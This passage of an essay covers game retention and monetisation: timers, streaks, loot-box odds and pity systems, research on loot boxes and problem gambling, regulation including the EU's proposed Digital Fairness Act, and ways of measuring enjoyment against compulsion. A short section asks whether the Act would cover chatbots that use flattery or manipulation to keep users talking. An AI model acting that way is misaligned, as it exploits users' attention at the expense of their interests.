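Timers can benefit players by ending a session. Someone who would otherwise play late into the night might be grateful to run out of lives. In *Game dynamics that support snacking, not feasting*, Alexandrovsky, Friehs and colleagues studied casual games that encourage a few minutes of play each day. They suggest that this pattern may be both the most profitable for companies and the most enjoyable for players.

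The argument that wait timers protect players from long sessions is weaker when the studio sells a way around the wait. A protective limit should be hardest to bypass for people who have trouble stopping, but the players who most want to continue are the ones most likely to pay to remove it. A studio that mainly wanted to prevent long sessions could let players set their own limit and refuse to sell extra lives beyond it.

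Streaks are easier to justify outside games. Milkman (2021), in *The Power and Pitfalls of Gamification*, gives the example of Duolingo, a language-learning app whose users get a streak for practicing several days in a row. Someone who wants to learn Spanish has a reason to practice today even if she doesn't feel like it, and the streak adds another. It stops helping if she starts doing the shortest possible lesson before midnight to keep the streak. A match-three player rarely has such a reason to play today instead of tomorrow, so a streak that brings in a reluctant player is harder to justify.

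Usage data alone can't show whether a streak supports a habit or feels like a chore, because people visit daily in both cases. A company could hide the counter from a random half of the people who have a streak, then compare how often the two groups return and ask both how they feel about the counter. Suppose the people without it visit less often. If they want it back, the streak was helping them do something they wanted to do, but if they are relieved, it was mostly an obligation.

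Timers and appointments need slightly different tests. To test a timer, a studio could give some players unlimited lives for a month and then ask whether they had played more than they meant to. If many had, the timer was protecting them. To test an appointment, the studio could stop crops from withering. If players then visited at more convenient times and liked the game at least as much, the deadline had been raising the studio's visit count without benefiting players.

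Studios seldom ask such questions about stopping, and academics have also neglected them. In *Disengagement From Games*, Alexandrovsky, Gerling and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers have learned much more about drawing players in than about how they leave.

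## Loot boxes and paid random rewards

A loot box is a purchase or reward whose contents depend on chance, such as a card pack, a prize wheel or a "gacha" draw, named after Japanese capsule-toy machines. Unlike timers and streaks, which influence when people play, loot boxes influence how much they pay, because buyers can't know in advance what a particular item will cost them. Many games also give boxes away, but the arguments about harm mostly concern boxes bought with money or with a game currency that costs money.

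### What a rare item costs

Suppose each draw has the same probability p of producing the item a player wants, regardless of earlier draws. The player will need 1/p draws on average, and the chance of still lacking the item after n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, the average is 100 draws, but about 37% of buyers still lack the item after 100. That share is almost the same for any rare item after 1/p draws, such as 200 draws at 0.5%.

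If an item has a 1% chance of appearing in each draw, half of buyers get it by the 69th draw. The average is higher because a minority of buyers are very unlucky. One in ten still lacks the item after 229 draws, and one in a hundred after 458. At a hypothetical price of $1.50 a draw, half of buyers pay about $100 or less, one in ten pays more than $340, and one in a hundred pays more than $680.

Many games limit this bad luck by guaranteeing the prize after a fixed number of draws, which players call a "pity" system. The table shows how a guarantee on the 100th draw affects a 1% item.

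| | No guarantee | Guaranteed on the 100th draw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of draws | 100 | 63 |
| Half of buyers have the item by | Draw 69 | Draw 69 |
| Share who need at least 100 draws | 37% | 37% |
| Share who need more than 200 draws | 13% | None |
| Average cost at $1.50 a draw | $150 | $95 |
| Highest possible cost | No limit | $150 |

The guarantee doesn't affect anyone who gets the item within 99 draws. The remaining 37% all pay $150, so the highest price is also by far the most common.

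A guarantee also gives players a good reason to continue. Without one, a player who has failed 80 times can expect to need another 100 draws, and she would be wrong to think a win is due. With the guarantee, she can expect to need only 18 more, costing about $27. If she stops and the count later resets, she loses the progress she bought with her first $120.

### How game currencies hide the price

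Players usually buy a game currency first and spend it on draws, so few see a draw's price in dollars. Suppose a draw costs 150 gems, and the shop sells 500 gems for $5 or 6,000 for $50. The smaller pack pays for three draws and leaves 50 gems, too few for another. A draw costs $1.50 with the smaller pack and $1.25 with the larger one. Some games add a second currency that players must exchange for the first.

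To work out what a 1% item will cost, a player has to convert gems into dollars and then divide by the odds. The consumer group BEUC argues in BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that paid currencies hide the real cost of purchases, and it wants the EU to ban them. European consumer authorities have objected to the bundles as well as to unclear prices, according to Servant Volquin (2026), in *Video games. Will the European Commission ban virtual currencies?*

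### When loot boxes earn more than direct sale

Chen, Elmachtoub, Hamilton and Lei (2021), in *Loot Box Pricing and Design*, worked out when a studio earns more from loot boxes than from selling each item at a fixed price. They compared a "traditional" box, which can contain items the buyer already has, with a "unique" box, which contains only items the buyer doesn't have. In their model, customers know the odds and stop buying once the next box is worth less to them, on average, than its price.

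In a simple example of the model, a game has 100 items, and each player values each item at between $0 and $2, with every amount equally likely. The best fixed price is $1. Each player then buys about half the items, and the studio earns $50 per player.

With unique boxes, the studio can set a single price of just under $1 a box and sell nearly all 100 to nearly every player, for almost $100 per player. This works because, although players disagree about what any one item is worth, the average over many items is close to $1 for everyone.

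Traditional boxes become less attractive as a player's collection grows, because more of the contents are duplicates. The best price for the studio is about 37 cents. At that price, players buy around 100 boxes, collect about 63 different items and stop, because the next box has only a 37% chance of containing something new. The studio earns about $37 per player, less than it would from selling the items directly.

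Chen and colleagues proved in general that, as the number of items grows, unique boxes earn as much as any selling method could, while traditional boxes earn only about 37% of that. Traditional boxes can earn more than direct sale if a few players value an item very highly and most hardly want it, because no fixed price suits both groups.

Customers get almost no value beyond the price they pay for unique boxes, but they get some from traditional boxes. Chen and colleagues also found that a seller can earn significantly more by misstating the odds, which is a reason to check the odds a studio publishes.

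No buyer in the model gets a thrill from gambling, misjudges the odds or chases losses. Loot boxes can therefore be profitable without exploiting anyone's weaknesses, and a studio's profits from them are not evidence of harm on their own. Researchers have to study real buyers to find out whether they resemble the ones in the model.

### Spending and problem gambling

Zendle and Cairns (2018) surveyed 7,422 gamers, recruited through Reddit, for *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*. They asked how much people spent on loot boxes and gave them a standard questionnaire on problem gambling, which covers behavior such as betting more than one can afford. People with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes. Severity accounted for 5.4% of the variation in loot-box spending, but only 0.4% of the variation in spending on other in-game items. This difference suggests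 that chance matters, and that people with gambling problems don't simply spend more on everything.

Later studies have mostly found the same link. *Loot boxes, problem gambling and problem video gaming* (Spicer, Nicklin and colleagues, 2022) combined earlier surveys and found a correlation of 0.27 between loot-box purchasing and problem gambling. A 2021 meta-analysis by Garea, Drummond and colleagues had found a similar figure. If both measures followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.27 would mean that about 59% of people with above-average loot-box spending also had above-average gambling scores, compared with 41% of everyone else. That difference is real but far too small to identify a problem gambler from their spending.

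Spicer and colleagues found a stronger correlation, of 0.40, between loot boxes and problem gaming. This is partly expected, since people who play excessively have more opportunities to buy them.

Combining surveys reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct flaws the surveys share. Most relied on people's own estimates of their spending, and many used volunteers from online forums. An association with problem gambling also doesn't establish lower wellbeing. *Loot box spending is associated with problem gambling but not mental wellbeing* (Etchells, Morgan and Quintana, 2022) reports a link between spending and problem gambling, but none between spending and wellbeing.

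### Do loot boxes cause gambling problems?

Loot boxes might teach people to enjoy paying for a chance to win and so lead them to casinos and betting sites. Or people who already have gambling problems might buy loot boxes because they resemble gambling. Impulsive people might also be drawn to both, even if neither leads to the other. A survey at one point in time would find the same correlation between loot box purchases and gambling in all three cases.

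Following people over time helps to establish whether loot box spending or gambling came first. Brooks and Clark (2023), in *The gamblers of the future?*, surveyed 636 gamers aged 18 to 26 and contacted them again six months later. Among those who did not gamble at the start, people who had spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have begun gambling, and they also spent more on it. This is some evidence that loot boxes lead to gambling. But a growing taste for risk might lead a young person to buy loot boxes first and gamble later, even if the loot boxes had no effect.

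For *Loot boxes and problem gambling*, Spicer, Fullwood and colleagues (2022) questioned people who had both used loot boxes and gambled. Some reported that loot boxes had led them to gamble, and others that gambling had led them to loot boxes.

Blizzard stopped selling loot boxes in its game Heroes of the Storm in 2019. In *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed from a game*, Zendle (2019) surveyed 112 players before and after the change. Problem gamblers' spending in the game fell significantly, while other groups' spending did not. The sample was small and no comparison group kept the boxes, so the fall might have had other causes. If removing the boxes did cause it, they had been bringing in extra money from people with gambling problems, whether or not they had caused those problems.

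A studio could test whether loot boxes increase gambling by selling them to a random half of new players, selling the same items directly to the rest, and asking both groups about gambling a year later. This would be hard to justify in a new game because it would deliberately expose people to a possible harm. In a game that already sells loot boxes, the studio would only have to remove them for half the players.

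If loot boxes create new gamblers, keeping the boxes away from teenagers would prevent the most harm. Spending limits would help even if the boxes only attract people who already have a gambling problem, because those people can still lose money they can't afford.

### What sales records can't show

Loot-box revenue comes disproportionately from a minority of buyers, like other revenue in free-to-play games. Zendle, Petrovskaya and Wardle (2020), in *How do loot boxes make money?*, analyzed about 1.5 million purchases by 386,000 Chinese players of Counter-Strike: Global Offensive and Dota 2, and found that the top 1% of spenders supplied roughly a quarter of the revenue. Close, Spicer and colleagues (2021), in *Secondary analysis of loot box data*, combined surveys of 7,767 buyers and found that the top 5%, who spent more than $100 a month, accounted for about half of all spending.

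Close and colleagues found that loot-box spending had almost no correlation with income, but a correlation of about 0.34 with the severity of gambling problems. In *Lifting the Lid on Loot-Boxes*, a report for the charity GambleAware, Close and Lloyd (2021) put about a third of the top spenders in the problem-gambling category. That estimate comes from volunteers, so the true proportion may be different, but it suggests that a studio can't tell from high spending alone whether a player is a problem gambler or an enthusiast.

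Two hypothetical players each spend $300 a month on draws. One is a collector with a good salary who set herself that limit and looks forward to each new release. The other has tried to stop several times and is behind on his rent. The studio's records show the same purchases, high retention and lifetime value for both. If an A/B test raised both players' spending by a tenth, the two increases would count as equally good.

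More detailed records don't always show whether a player is chasing losses, a common sign of problem gambling. A burst of purchases after many failed draws looks like chasing losses, but if the game guarantees the prize on the 100th draw, a player who has failed 80 times may be making a sensible decision to pay for the last 20.

To tell the two players apart, the studio would need to know what the spending means to them. It could ask heavy spenders whether they had spent more than they intended, had tried to cut down, and could afford it. It could also offer a spending limit and record who sets one and who then tries to raise it late at night.

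### Belgium's ban and other attempts at regulation

Some governments have tried to apply existing gambling laws. In April 2018, Belgium's Gaming Commission concluded that paid loot boxes in games including FIFA 18 and Overwatch were illegal gambling. Electronic Arts stopped selling FIFA's game currency in Belgium in January 2019.

Many other companies kept selling random rewards. In *Breaking Ban*, Xiao (2023) checked the 100 highest-earning iPhone games in Belgium and found that 82 still made money from them. The ban may therefore have moved some sales from companies that obeyed it to companies that didn't. Xiao didn't measure how much people spent, so the ban could still have reduced spending overall, for instance by reducing spending on FIFA.

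Gambling law also depends on definitions that courts can interpret differently. The Dutch gambling regulator fined Electronic Arts €10 million over FIFA's card packs, but the country's highest administrative court overturned the fine in March 2022. The court treated the packs as part of a game of skill rather than a separate game of chance, because most players open them to play football matches.

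China has required companies to publish loot box odds. *Gaming the system* (Xiao, Henderson and colleagues, 2021) found that about 96% of the high-earning games with loot boxes did so, but only 5.5% displayed them prominently on the purchase page. Disclosure rules evidently need to specify where the information appears.

The United States has used consumer and privacy law to regulate loot boxes. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission announced a $20 million settlement with the company behind Genshin Impact, a role-playing game that sells random draws for characters. The commission alleged that the company misled players about the odds and cost of prizes and illegally collected children's personal data. The company disputed many of the allegations but agreed to settle, so no court ruled on them.

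Genshin Impact shows how hard it can be for players to work out what a prize will cost. For years, each draw had a 0.6% base chance of a top-ranked prize, with one guaranteed within 90 draws. That prize had a 50% chance of being the featured character. If it wasn't, the player's next top-ranked prize was certain to be, so the worst case was 180 draws. At about $2 a draw, that came to roughly $360, which the player had to convert through several in-game currencies.

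Under the settlement, the company can't sell loot boxes to players under 16 without a parent's consent. It must also disclose the odds and the exchange rates between its currencies, and let people buy loot boxes directly with real money. These terms apply only to this company.

### The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed much broader rules, the Digital Fairness Act, on November 11, 2026. A year earlier, the European Parliament had asked for action on loot boxes and in-app currencies in a non-binding resolution that passed by 483 votes to 92, according to *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*. The act is not yet law, and Parliament and the member states can still change it. Companies would have 12 months to comply after it entered into force. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls that period short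 for rules that would require companies across the internet to redesign their interfaces.

The main rules for games are as follows.

| Feature | For all players | Extra rules for under-18s |
|---|---|---|
| Paid loot boxes | Games show the odds and let players turn the boxes off | No sales |
| Paid game currencies | Games show the real-money value of whatever players buy with them | Off unless a parent approves |
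| Paying to win or to progress | No specific ban | No sales |
| Features that encourage compulsive use | Users can turn them off | The separate KIDS Act proposal also deals with addictive design |

The extra rules cover games aimed at minors and any player the company knows "with reasonable certainty" to be under 18. *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026) explains that companies would have to calculate real-money values without bulk discounts. In the earlier example, the game would list a draw at $1.50, or the equivalent in euros, even for a player who had bought the larger pack. It would also have to show the 1% chance of getting the item. As Petrov describes the rules, though, the player would still have to work out herself that the item costs $150 on average.

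For players under 18, the proposal would affect much more than loot boxes. Petrov writes that the ban on paying to progress includes paid ways past artificial difficulty walls. That probably covers paying to skip the five-day gate in the match-three game that Ascarza and colleagues studied, and perhaps buying boosters for a hard level. Studios could keep their gates but could no longer charge players under 18 to skip them.

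### Which games count as aimed at minors

Much depends on how regulators decide whom a game is for. They would count age ratings as evidence, and the trade groups Video Games Europe and the European Games Developer Federation say this treats every game rated below 18 as directed at children. A leaked draft also counted minors as a significant part of a game's audience if they made up at least 25% of it, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *EU’s draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes* (2026).

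PEGI, the European age-rating system, has rated games that sell paid random items at 16 or higher since June 2026. Petrov points out that under the trade groups' reading, a 16 rating given because a game sells loot boxes would bar it from selling them. A studio would need an 18 rating to keep selling them to adults.

The trade groups call the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate". Germany's industry association objects that 6-year-olds and 17-year-olds would face the same bans. Petrov, citing the trade publication Game Developer, notes that the proposal doesn't explain how a game with both adult and teenage players should handle purchases needed to progress.

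The rules would be easier to enforce than Belgium's ban. In large cross-border cases, the Commission could investigate companies itself and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. It would still have to find the violations, and Xiao's results suggest there could be a great many.

The proposal doesn't exempt ordinary gambling either. Tupikova (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act Covers Gambling, European Lotteries Object*, reports that the lotteries' association wants lawmakers to add an exemption.

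### Addictive features and the off switch

*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) reports that the proposed Digital Fairness Act and KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Digital Fairness Act would let adults turn off features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably have foreseen would do so (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). Because foreseeable effects count, a studio couldn't defend itself by saying that it never meant to make anyone play compulsively.

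Petrov's examples are streaks and notifications that the user did nothing to trigger. An off switch suits such features because some people find them useful and others find them a burden. It would also give studios information they now lack. If many players turned off a streak and kept playing, that would be good evidence that they had felt it as pressure. If few did, the evidence would be weaker, because most people never change their settings.

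For the same reason, the people who most need the switch may not use it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it leaves too much of the work to users. A rule that turned such features off by default would protect more people, though those who like their streaks would have to find the setting to turn them back on.

ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, makes the opposite criticism, calling addictive design a "made-up category". It says the Commission confuses addiction with attention and engagement, since books and television can also be hard to put down. The objection has some merit, because a high retention rate doesn't show that anyone plays compulsively. But letting people turn off a streak is justified because some users would rather not have one and the option does little harm to everyone else, even without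 proof that streaks cause a medical disorder. A complete ban would need stronger evidence.

According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the measures will prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers. That figure includes the value of lost time, so the Commission is treating some engagement as harm.

### Would it cover AI chatbots?

The proposal's general ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces would apply to any business with an online interface for consumers, whatever its business model, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. That would include an AI company that offers a chatbot to people in the EU. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the text also counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". A chatbot that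 manipulated people into staying in a conversation could therefore break the rules even if nobody bought anything.

The off switch would probably apply to a chatbot's streaks or unprompted messages, which work much as they do in games. It seems harder to apply to flattery that keeps people talking, because flattery is part of how the model writes and has no separate setting. A regulator would also first have to show that the flattery encourages compulsive use.

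The proposal also deals with AI agents that act for people, for example by doing their shopping. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether it would protect consumers well in such cases.

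## How enjoyment and compulsion have been measured

A regulator trying to show that a feature encourages compulsive play, or a studio trying to learn whether people enjoy its game, has to measure more than how much people play. Enjoyment is the pleasure people take in playing. Compulsion is harder to define, but most definitions involve feeling unable to stop or continuing to play despite wanting to play less.

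### What studios record

While Microsoft was developing the shooting game Halo 3, players in some tests got a pop-up box every few minutes where they rated how engaged, interested or frustrated they were, according to a Wired article quoted in Neuroscience Marketing's *Halo 3*. Researchers also watched through one-way mirrors, mapped players' routes from the game's logs and had people talk out loud as they played.

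Ratings and logs are more useful together. If logs show that most players die several times at the same bridge, a frustration rating from that moment helps show whether they are enjoying a hard fight or are fed up. *Tracking real-time user experience (TRUE)*, a 2008 paper on Microsoft's method, argues that logs record what players did, but that explaining why also requires data on their attitudes.

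Survey prompts interrupt the game, and players may answer politely because the company is watching them. A laboratory test can't show how someone will feel after three months of daily rewards. Its participants have also agreed to stay, so their continued play is weak evidence of enjoyment or compulsion.

Sensors can measure players' reactions without interrupting play. *Using Biometrics to Reveal Insights into the Player Experience*, in UXPA Magazine, describes how researchers can track heart rate, breathing, brain waves and facial muscles while watching the player's screen. But a player's heart can race from delight or anger. In the Candy Crush experiment on near misses, players' heart rates were about as high after a near miss as after a win, although they found near misses more frustrating.

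Combining several methods helps but takes a lot of work. In *Atari Games Challenge*, Jarma Montoya, Manca and colleagues (2026) collected logs, surveys, sensor readings and spoken recollections from 19 people who played three old Atari games. A studio that adds 50 levels every two weeks could hardly do this for each level.

Microsoft sold Halo for an upfront price, so it had good reason to care whether buyers liked the game. Free-to-play studios have more reason to watch return visits, and this can change what "engagement" means. One example is *Predicting Game Difficulty and Engagement Using AI Players* (2021), by Roohi, Guckelsberger and colleagues from Aalto University and Rovio, the maker of Angry Birds. They quote a definition of engagement as a quality of experience that includes challenge, positive feelings and novelty, but they measure it by churn, the share of players who try a level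 of Angry Birds Dream Blast and then quit or stay away for a long time.

They reason that a problem with any of these ingredients can make a player leave. But people may also stay with a dull game because of a streak or a friend.

Developers' published accounts give little sign that studios measured compulsion. Microsoft's prompts covered engagement, interest and frustration, and Activision's surveys cover fun. Davis, Steury and Pagulayan, who worked on user research at Microsoft, write that researchers like them want players to enjoy the experience. In the same passage, they say that schedules of reinforcement, meaning the timing of rewards, are key to keeping players engaged. Slot machines also rely on such schedules. Some studios may have studied compulsion privately, but a studio using only the standard measurements would count a compulsive player as a well-retained one.

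### Engagement inferred from persistence

In *The Physics of Fun*, Reguera, Colomer-de-Simón and colleagues (2019) tried to quantify fun from behavior alone. For two years, they followed 11,836,502 people who had installed Candy Crush Saga on Facebook in the first week of 2014. Three of the six researchers worked at King, including Jan Wedekind, who has also described the company's fun scores.

They model each level as a race. The "pass time" is the average number of attempts players would need to clear the level if they never gave up. The "abandon time" is the average number they would make before giving up if the level were secretly impossible. A player moves on if she passes before her patience runs out. Neither time is directly observable, but both can be estimated:

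pass time = e / (1 − c)

abandon time = e / c

Here e is the average number of attempts by players who cleared the level, and c is the share of players who quit there. Suppose players who clear a level take four attempts on average and 2% of players quit. The pass time is then about 4.1 attempts and the abandon time is 200. If a later level also takes four attempts but only 0.5% quit, the abandon time is 800 and, in the model, players count as four times as engaged.

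After the first 10 to 20 levels, the abandon time grew roughly as the level number to the power 1.1, so players at level 200 would persist about 12 or 13 times as long as players at level 20. It grew similarly in four other King games. Reguera and colleagues call this a "happy-get-happier" mechanism, and the newsletter Liquid & Grit presents the results as an explanation of how a player comes to love a game.

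However, nobody asked the players whether they were happy, and the curve could rise simply because impatient people leave. Suppose half of all players give up after 50 attempts on average and the other half after 500, regardless of the level. The abandon time for the whole group starts at about 91 attempts and rises to 500 once the impatient half has gone, even though nobody has come to like the game more.

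Reguera and colleagues assume that all players are alike. They support this with a simulation that closely matched the share of players remaining at each level. But the simulation used the pass and abandon times for every level, which together imply the quitting rate, so the shares would have matched even if players differed greatly. The distribution of abandon times on individual levels is better evidence, since it had the shape expected of identical players. However, the distribution could look much the same on a level that most impatient players never reached.

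Even if individual players become more persistent, the cause might be pleasure, habit or reluctance to waste their progress. In the model, if persistence grows fast enough relative to difficulty, some players never quit as long as there are new levels. Reguera and colleagues call this the "enthusiastic" phase, and the King games fell just short of it. But players who wanted to stop and couldn't would produce the same data as players who were enjoying themselves.

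### Questionnaires about enjoyment

Many questionnaires about games draw on self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. According to the theory, people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy (acting by choice), competence (acting effectively) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). The theory predicts that people will enjoy an activity more, and feel better, if it meets these needs.

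A common example is the Player Experience of Need Satisfaction scale (PENS). In *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being*, Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski (2021) had players rate statements of this kind from 1 to 7.

| What the statement measures | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | "I experienced a lot of freedom in [the game]" |
| Competence | "I felt competent at [the game]" |
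| Relatedness | "I found the relationships I formed in [the game] fulfilling" |
| Enjoyment | "I think [the game] was fun to play" |
| Extrinsic motivation | "I played [the game] to escape" |

Extrinsic motivation means playing for a reason outside the game, such as a reward or a feeling of pressure. The statement about escape is hard to interpret. Someone who plays for ten minutes to forget a bad day at work may be glad she did, while someone who plays to avoid an overdue bill may not be. Reported competence is also hard to interpret, since a player may feel competent only because the game secretly helped her, as in the experiment where adjusted difficulty made people overconfident.

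*The Basic Needs in Games Scale (BANGS)* (2024) reports that earlier questionnaires do not measure relatedness well and often lack evidence that they work in a particular setting, such as a playtest. The new scale, tested on 1,246 people, measures the frustration of each need as well as its satisfaction. An abusive teammate frustrates a player's need for relatedness, for example, while a solitary puzzle game may simply leave it unsatisfied.

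Scores for enjoyment and the satisfaction of psychological needs can't rule out compulsion, because a player may feel free, skilled and amused all evening and still find it hard to go to bed.

### Wanting, liking and passion

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues showed that how much an animal wants a reward can change without a change in how much it likes it. They measured wanting by how readily rats sought and ate food, and liking by the rats' facial reactions, such as licking their lips at a sweet taste. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stopped seeking food but still reacted with pleasure to sugar in their mouths. In another experiment, electrical stimulation of the brain made rats eat more without any sign that they liked the food more. Berridge and Terry Robinson later used the distinction to explain why people with addictions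 may crave a drug that no longer gives them much pleasure.

By analogy, retention and persistence in games measure wanting. To separate wanting from liking, researchers could ask players to rate their urge to continue before a round and their pleasure after it. A feature that increased the urge but not the pleasure would be suspect. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether near misses, which seemed a likely example, have this effect.

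The psychologist Robert Vallerand distinguished two kinds of passion by how an activity fits into the rest of a person's life. Someone with a "harmonious" passion for games plays by choice and can put them aside for other things, while someone with an "obsessive" passion feels controlled by them. Vallerand's questionnaire measures each kind separately, with questions such as whether the activity is in harmony with the person's other activities and whether she has difficulty controlling her need to do it.

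Andrew Przybylski and three colleagues applied this to games in *Having to versus wanting to play* (2009), a survey of more than 1,300 players. Players with more harmonious passion reported greater enjoyment and more energy after playing, while those with more obsessive passion reported more hours of play and more tension afterwards. Obsessive passion was also more common among people whose basic needs were poorly met in daily life, so unhappiness may sometimes come before the obsession. Another study, described in the review *Health Benefits of Video Games in Adolescents and Young Adults*, linked harmonious passion to life satisfaction and obsessive passion to distress, and self-regulation explained much of both links.

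Both surveys compared different people, so they can't show whether a particular game makes its players obsessive. A studio could test this by giving the passion questionnaire to both groups in an A/B test.

Clinical definitions cover more severe cases. The World Health Organization defines gaming disorder as impaired control over gaming, giving it priority over other interests, and continuing despite harm. The pattern must seriously impair a person's life, normally for at least 12 months. The American Psychiatric Association lists internet gaming disorder as a condition for further research and proposes nine criteria, five of which a person must meet. One is playing to escape a bad mood, which many people do harmlessly. The association's description also mentions playing for 8 to 10 hours or more a day, or at least 30 hours a week.

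Johannes and colleagues note that many experts doubt whether the definitions and tests meet clinical standards. The high threshold for diagnosis also limits their use in judging a game's design. A countdown that led a million people to play 20 minutes a day longer than they wanted might not produce any diagnoses.

### Recorded playtime and well-being

If long hours reliably indicated compulsion, people who play more would tend to feel worse. For a long time, researchers had to test this using players' own estimates of their hours, which are inaccurate. In the study by Johannes and colleagues, recorded playtime explained only about 15% of the variation in the hours players reported.

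Researchers obtained playtime logs from Electronic Arts for Plants vs. Zombies: Battle for Neighborville and from Nintendo for Animal Crossing: New Horizons. They measured well-being by asking adult players how often they had felt various good and bad emotions over the past two weeks. Players who had played ten more hours in that time reported higher well-being, by 0.10 standard deviations among 468 Plants vs. Zombies players and 0.06 among 2,537 Animal Crossing players. Playtime explained about 1% of the variation in well-being.

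When the researchers added the answers about needs and motivation, they explained 29% of the variation in well-being among players of the first game and 15% among players of the second. Autonomy and relatedness predicted higher well-being in both games, and extrinsic motivation predicted lower well-being. Enjoyment did not significantly predict well-being in both games. Comparing the answers with hours played favors the answers, though, because someone in a good mood may rate both her life and her game highly, whereas a server records her hours. Fewer than 2% of the people invited took part.

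In *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022) surveyed 38,935 active players of seven games up to three times, two weeks apart, to see whether changes in play came before changes in well-being. When people played an hour a day more than usual, their later well-being was 0.03 points higher on a 13-point scale, with a plausible range from 0.09 lower to 0.16 higher. The researchers estimate that people would notice a change of about 0.26 points, so a typical player would need to add roughly ten hours a day to feel a difference.

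Motivation predicted later well-being somewhat better. A one-point rise in intrinsic motivation (playing for the game's own sake) was followed by a rise of 0.10 points in well-being and 0.18 in life satisfaction. A similar rise in extrinsic motivation was followed by falls of 0.09 and 0.11. But only the 0.18 figure was clearly different from zero, and even a one-point change in motivation, which is large for one person, had too small an effect on well-being for most people to notice.

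Many players also left the study early. They tended to be younger, less satisfied with life and more extrinsically motivated than those who stayed, so the study may have lost many of the people play was harming. When Vuorre and colleagues tried different assumptions about the missing answers, the estimated effect of playtime changed direction.

Later work found much the same for hours played. In *Registered report evidence suggests no relationship between objectively tracked video game playtime*, Ballou, Sewall and colleagues (2023) followed people for three months and found no effect of play on well-being, or of well-being on play, large enough to matter. The participants were adult Xbox players with an average age of 32, according to PsyPost's *Extensive gaming shows no harm to adult psychological well-being*. Ballou cautioned that heavy play may be more likely to displace important activities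 for children and teenagers.

Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being*, studied 703 American adults who played on Nintendo's Switch console. They compared well-being with playtime over periods ranging from the past hour to the past year and found no clear relationship, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful one. They also asked whether gaming supported or interfered with five parts of life, including work, social life and daily routines. Each extra point on this seven-point scale of "gaming life fit" was associated with well-being about 0.24 points higher on a five-point scale. The researchers acknowledge that the measure is new and that unhappy people may be quicker to blame their gaming.

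Players' accounts of their experience have predicted well-being better than hours played have, but the evidence that the experience causes the well-being is weak. An average effect near zero can hide harm to a minority. If an extra hour lowered well-being by half a point for 5% of players and raised it by 0.03 for everyone else, the average effect would be about zero. Most of these studies covered console and computer games, so they provide little evidence about phone games with gates and timers.

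### Do good sessions bring people back?

Studios that use retention as a proxy for enjoyment assume that people come back because they had a good time. Ballou, Földes and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this assumption in *All BANG, little buck*. For 30 days, they asked 555 American players how well their latest session had met their needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness, and checked logs from Xbox, Steam and Nintendo to see who played in the next 24 hours.

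People played after about half the surveys. When a session had scored one point higher than usual on a seven-point scale, they were only about one percentage point more likely to play again, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result was much the same over the next 6 or 12 hours.

The researchers then analyzed 101,602 sessions by 8,969 players of PowerWash Simulator, which had asked players to rate their experience roughly every ten minutes. Even a rise in a player's rating from 1 to 10, a far bigger change than normal, would predict a session only about six minutes longer and a next session starting less than four hours sooner.

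Ballou and colleagues suggest that habit or past rewards may have more influence on when people play. A satisfying session may even make people less eager to play again soon. If so, a studio that judges changes by next-day retention could reject one because it left players content.

The results make it risky to treat a small rise in return visits as evidence that players had more fun. Enjoyment could still affect retention, however. The researchers compared each person's better and worse sessions, whereas a studio compares versions of a game over weeks or months, and people may eventually abandon a game that keeps disappointing them. Meeting people's needs is also not quite the same as giving them pleasure.

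### Regret, limits and payment to stop

The simplest way to look for unwanted play is to ask people the next day whether they would rather have played less, the same amount or more. Someone in the middle of a level may not yet know. Some answers will reflect guilt, since people may say they regret gaming because others look down on it. An A/B test largely removes this problem, because such guilt should be about equally common in both groups. If 1,000 people in each group replied and about 30% wished they had played less, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than four percentage points between the groups.

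In their 30-day study, Ballou and colleagues asked people what they would have done instead of playing. About 40% of answers named something important, such as sleep, exercise, work or school. On those days, people rated the satisfaction of their needs in life lower by only 0.06 points out of seven. But it is hard to know what one would otherwise have done, and a single late night may do little harm even if a month of them would do more.

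Researchers can test whether people want to play less, and will act on it, by offering them an optional time limit. Someone who is happy with how much she plays gains nothing from setting one. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song used this idea in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits on their own apps. Over 12 weeks, this group spent 22 fewer minutes a day than the others on social media, web browsers and YouTube, a reduction of 16%. Because the limits were optional, people probably wanted to cut much of that time.

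The researchers also paid a randomly chosen group to cut down on social media for three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. People will give up things they enjoy if paid enough, so this drop alone doesn't indicate compulsion. But in the three weeks after the payments ended, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, which suggests that some of the earlier use had been habit. Allcott and colleagues used an economic model to estimate that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use.

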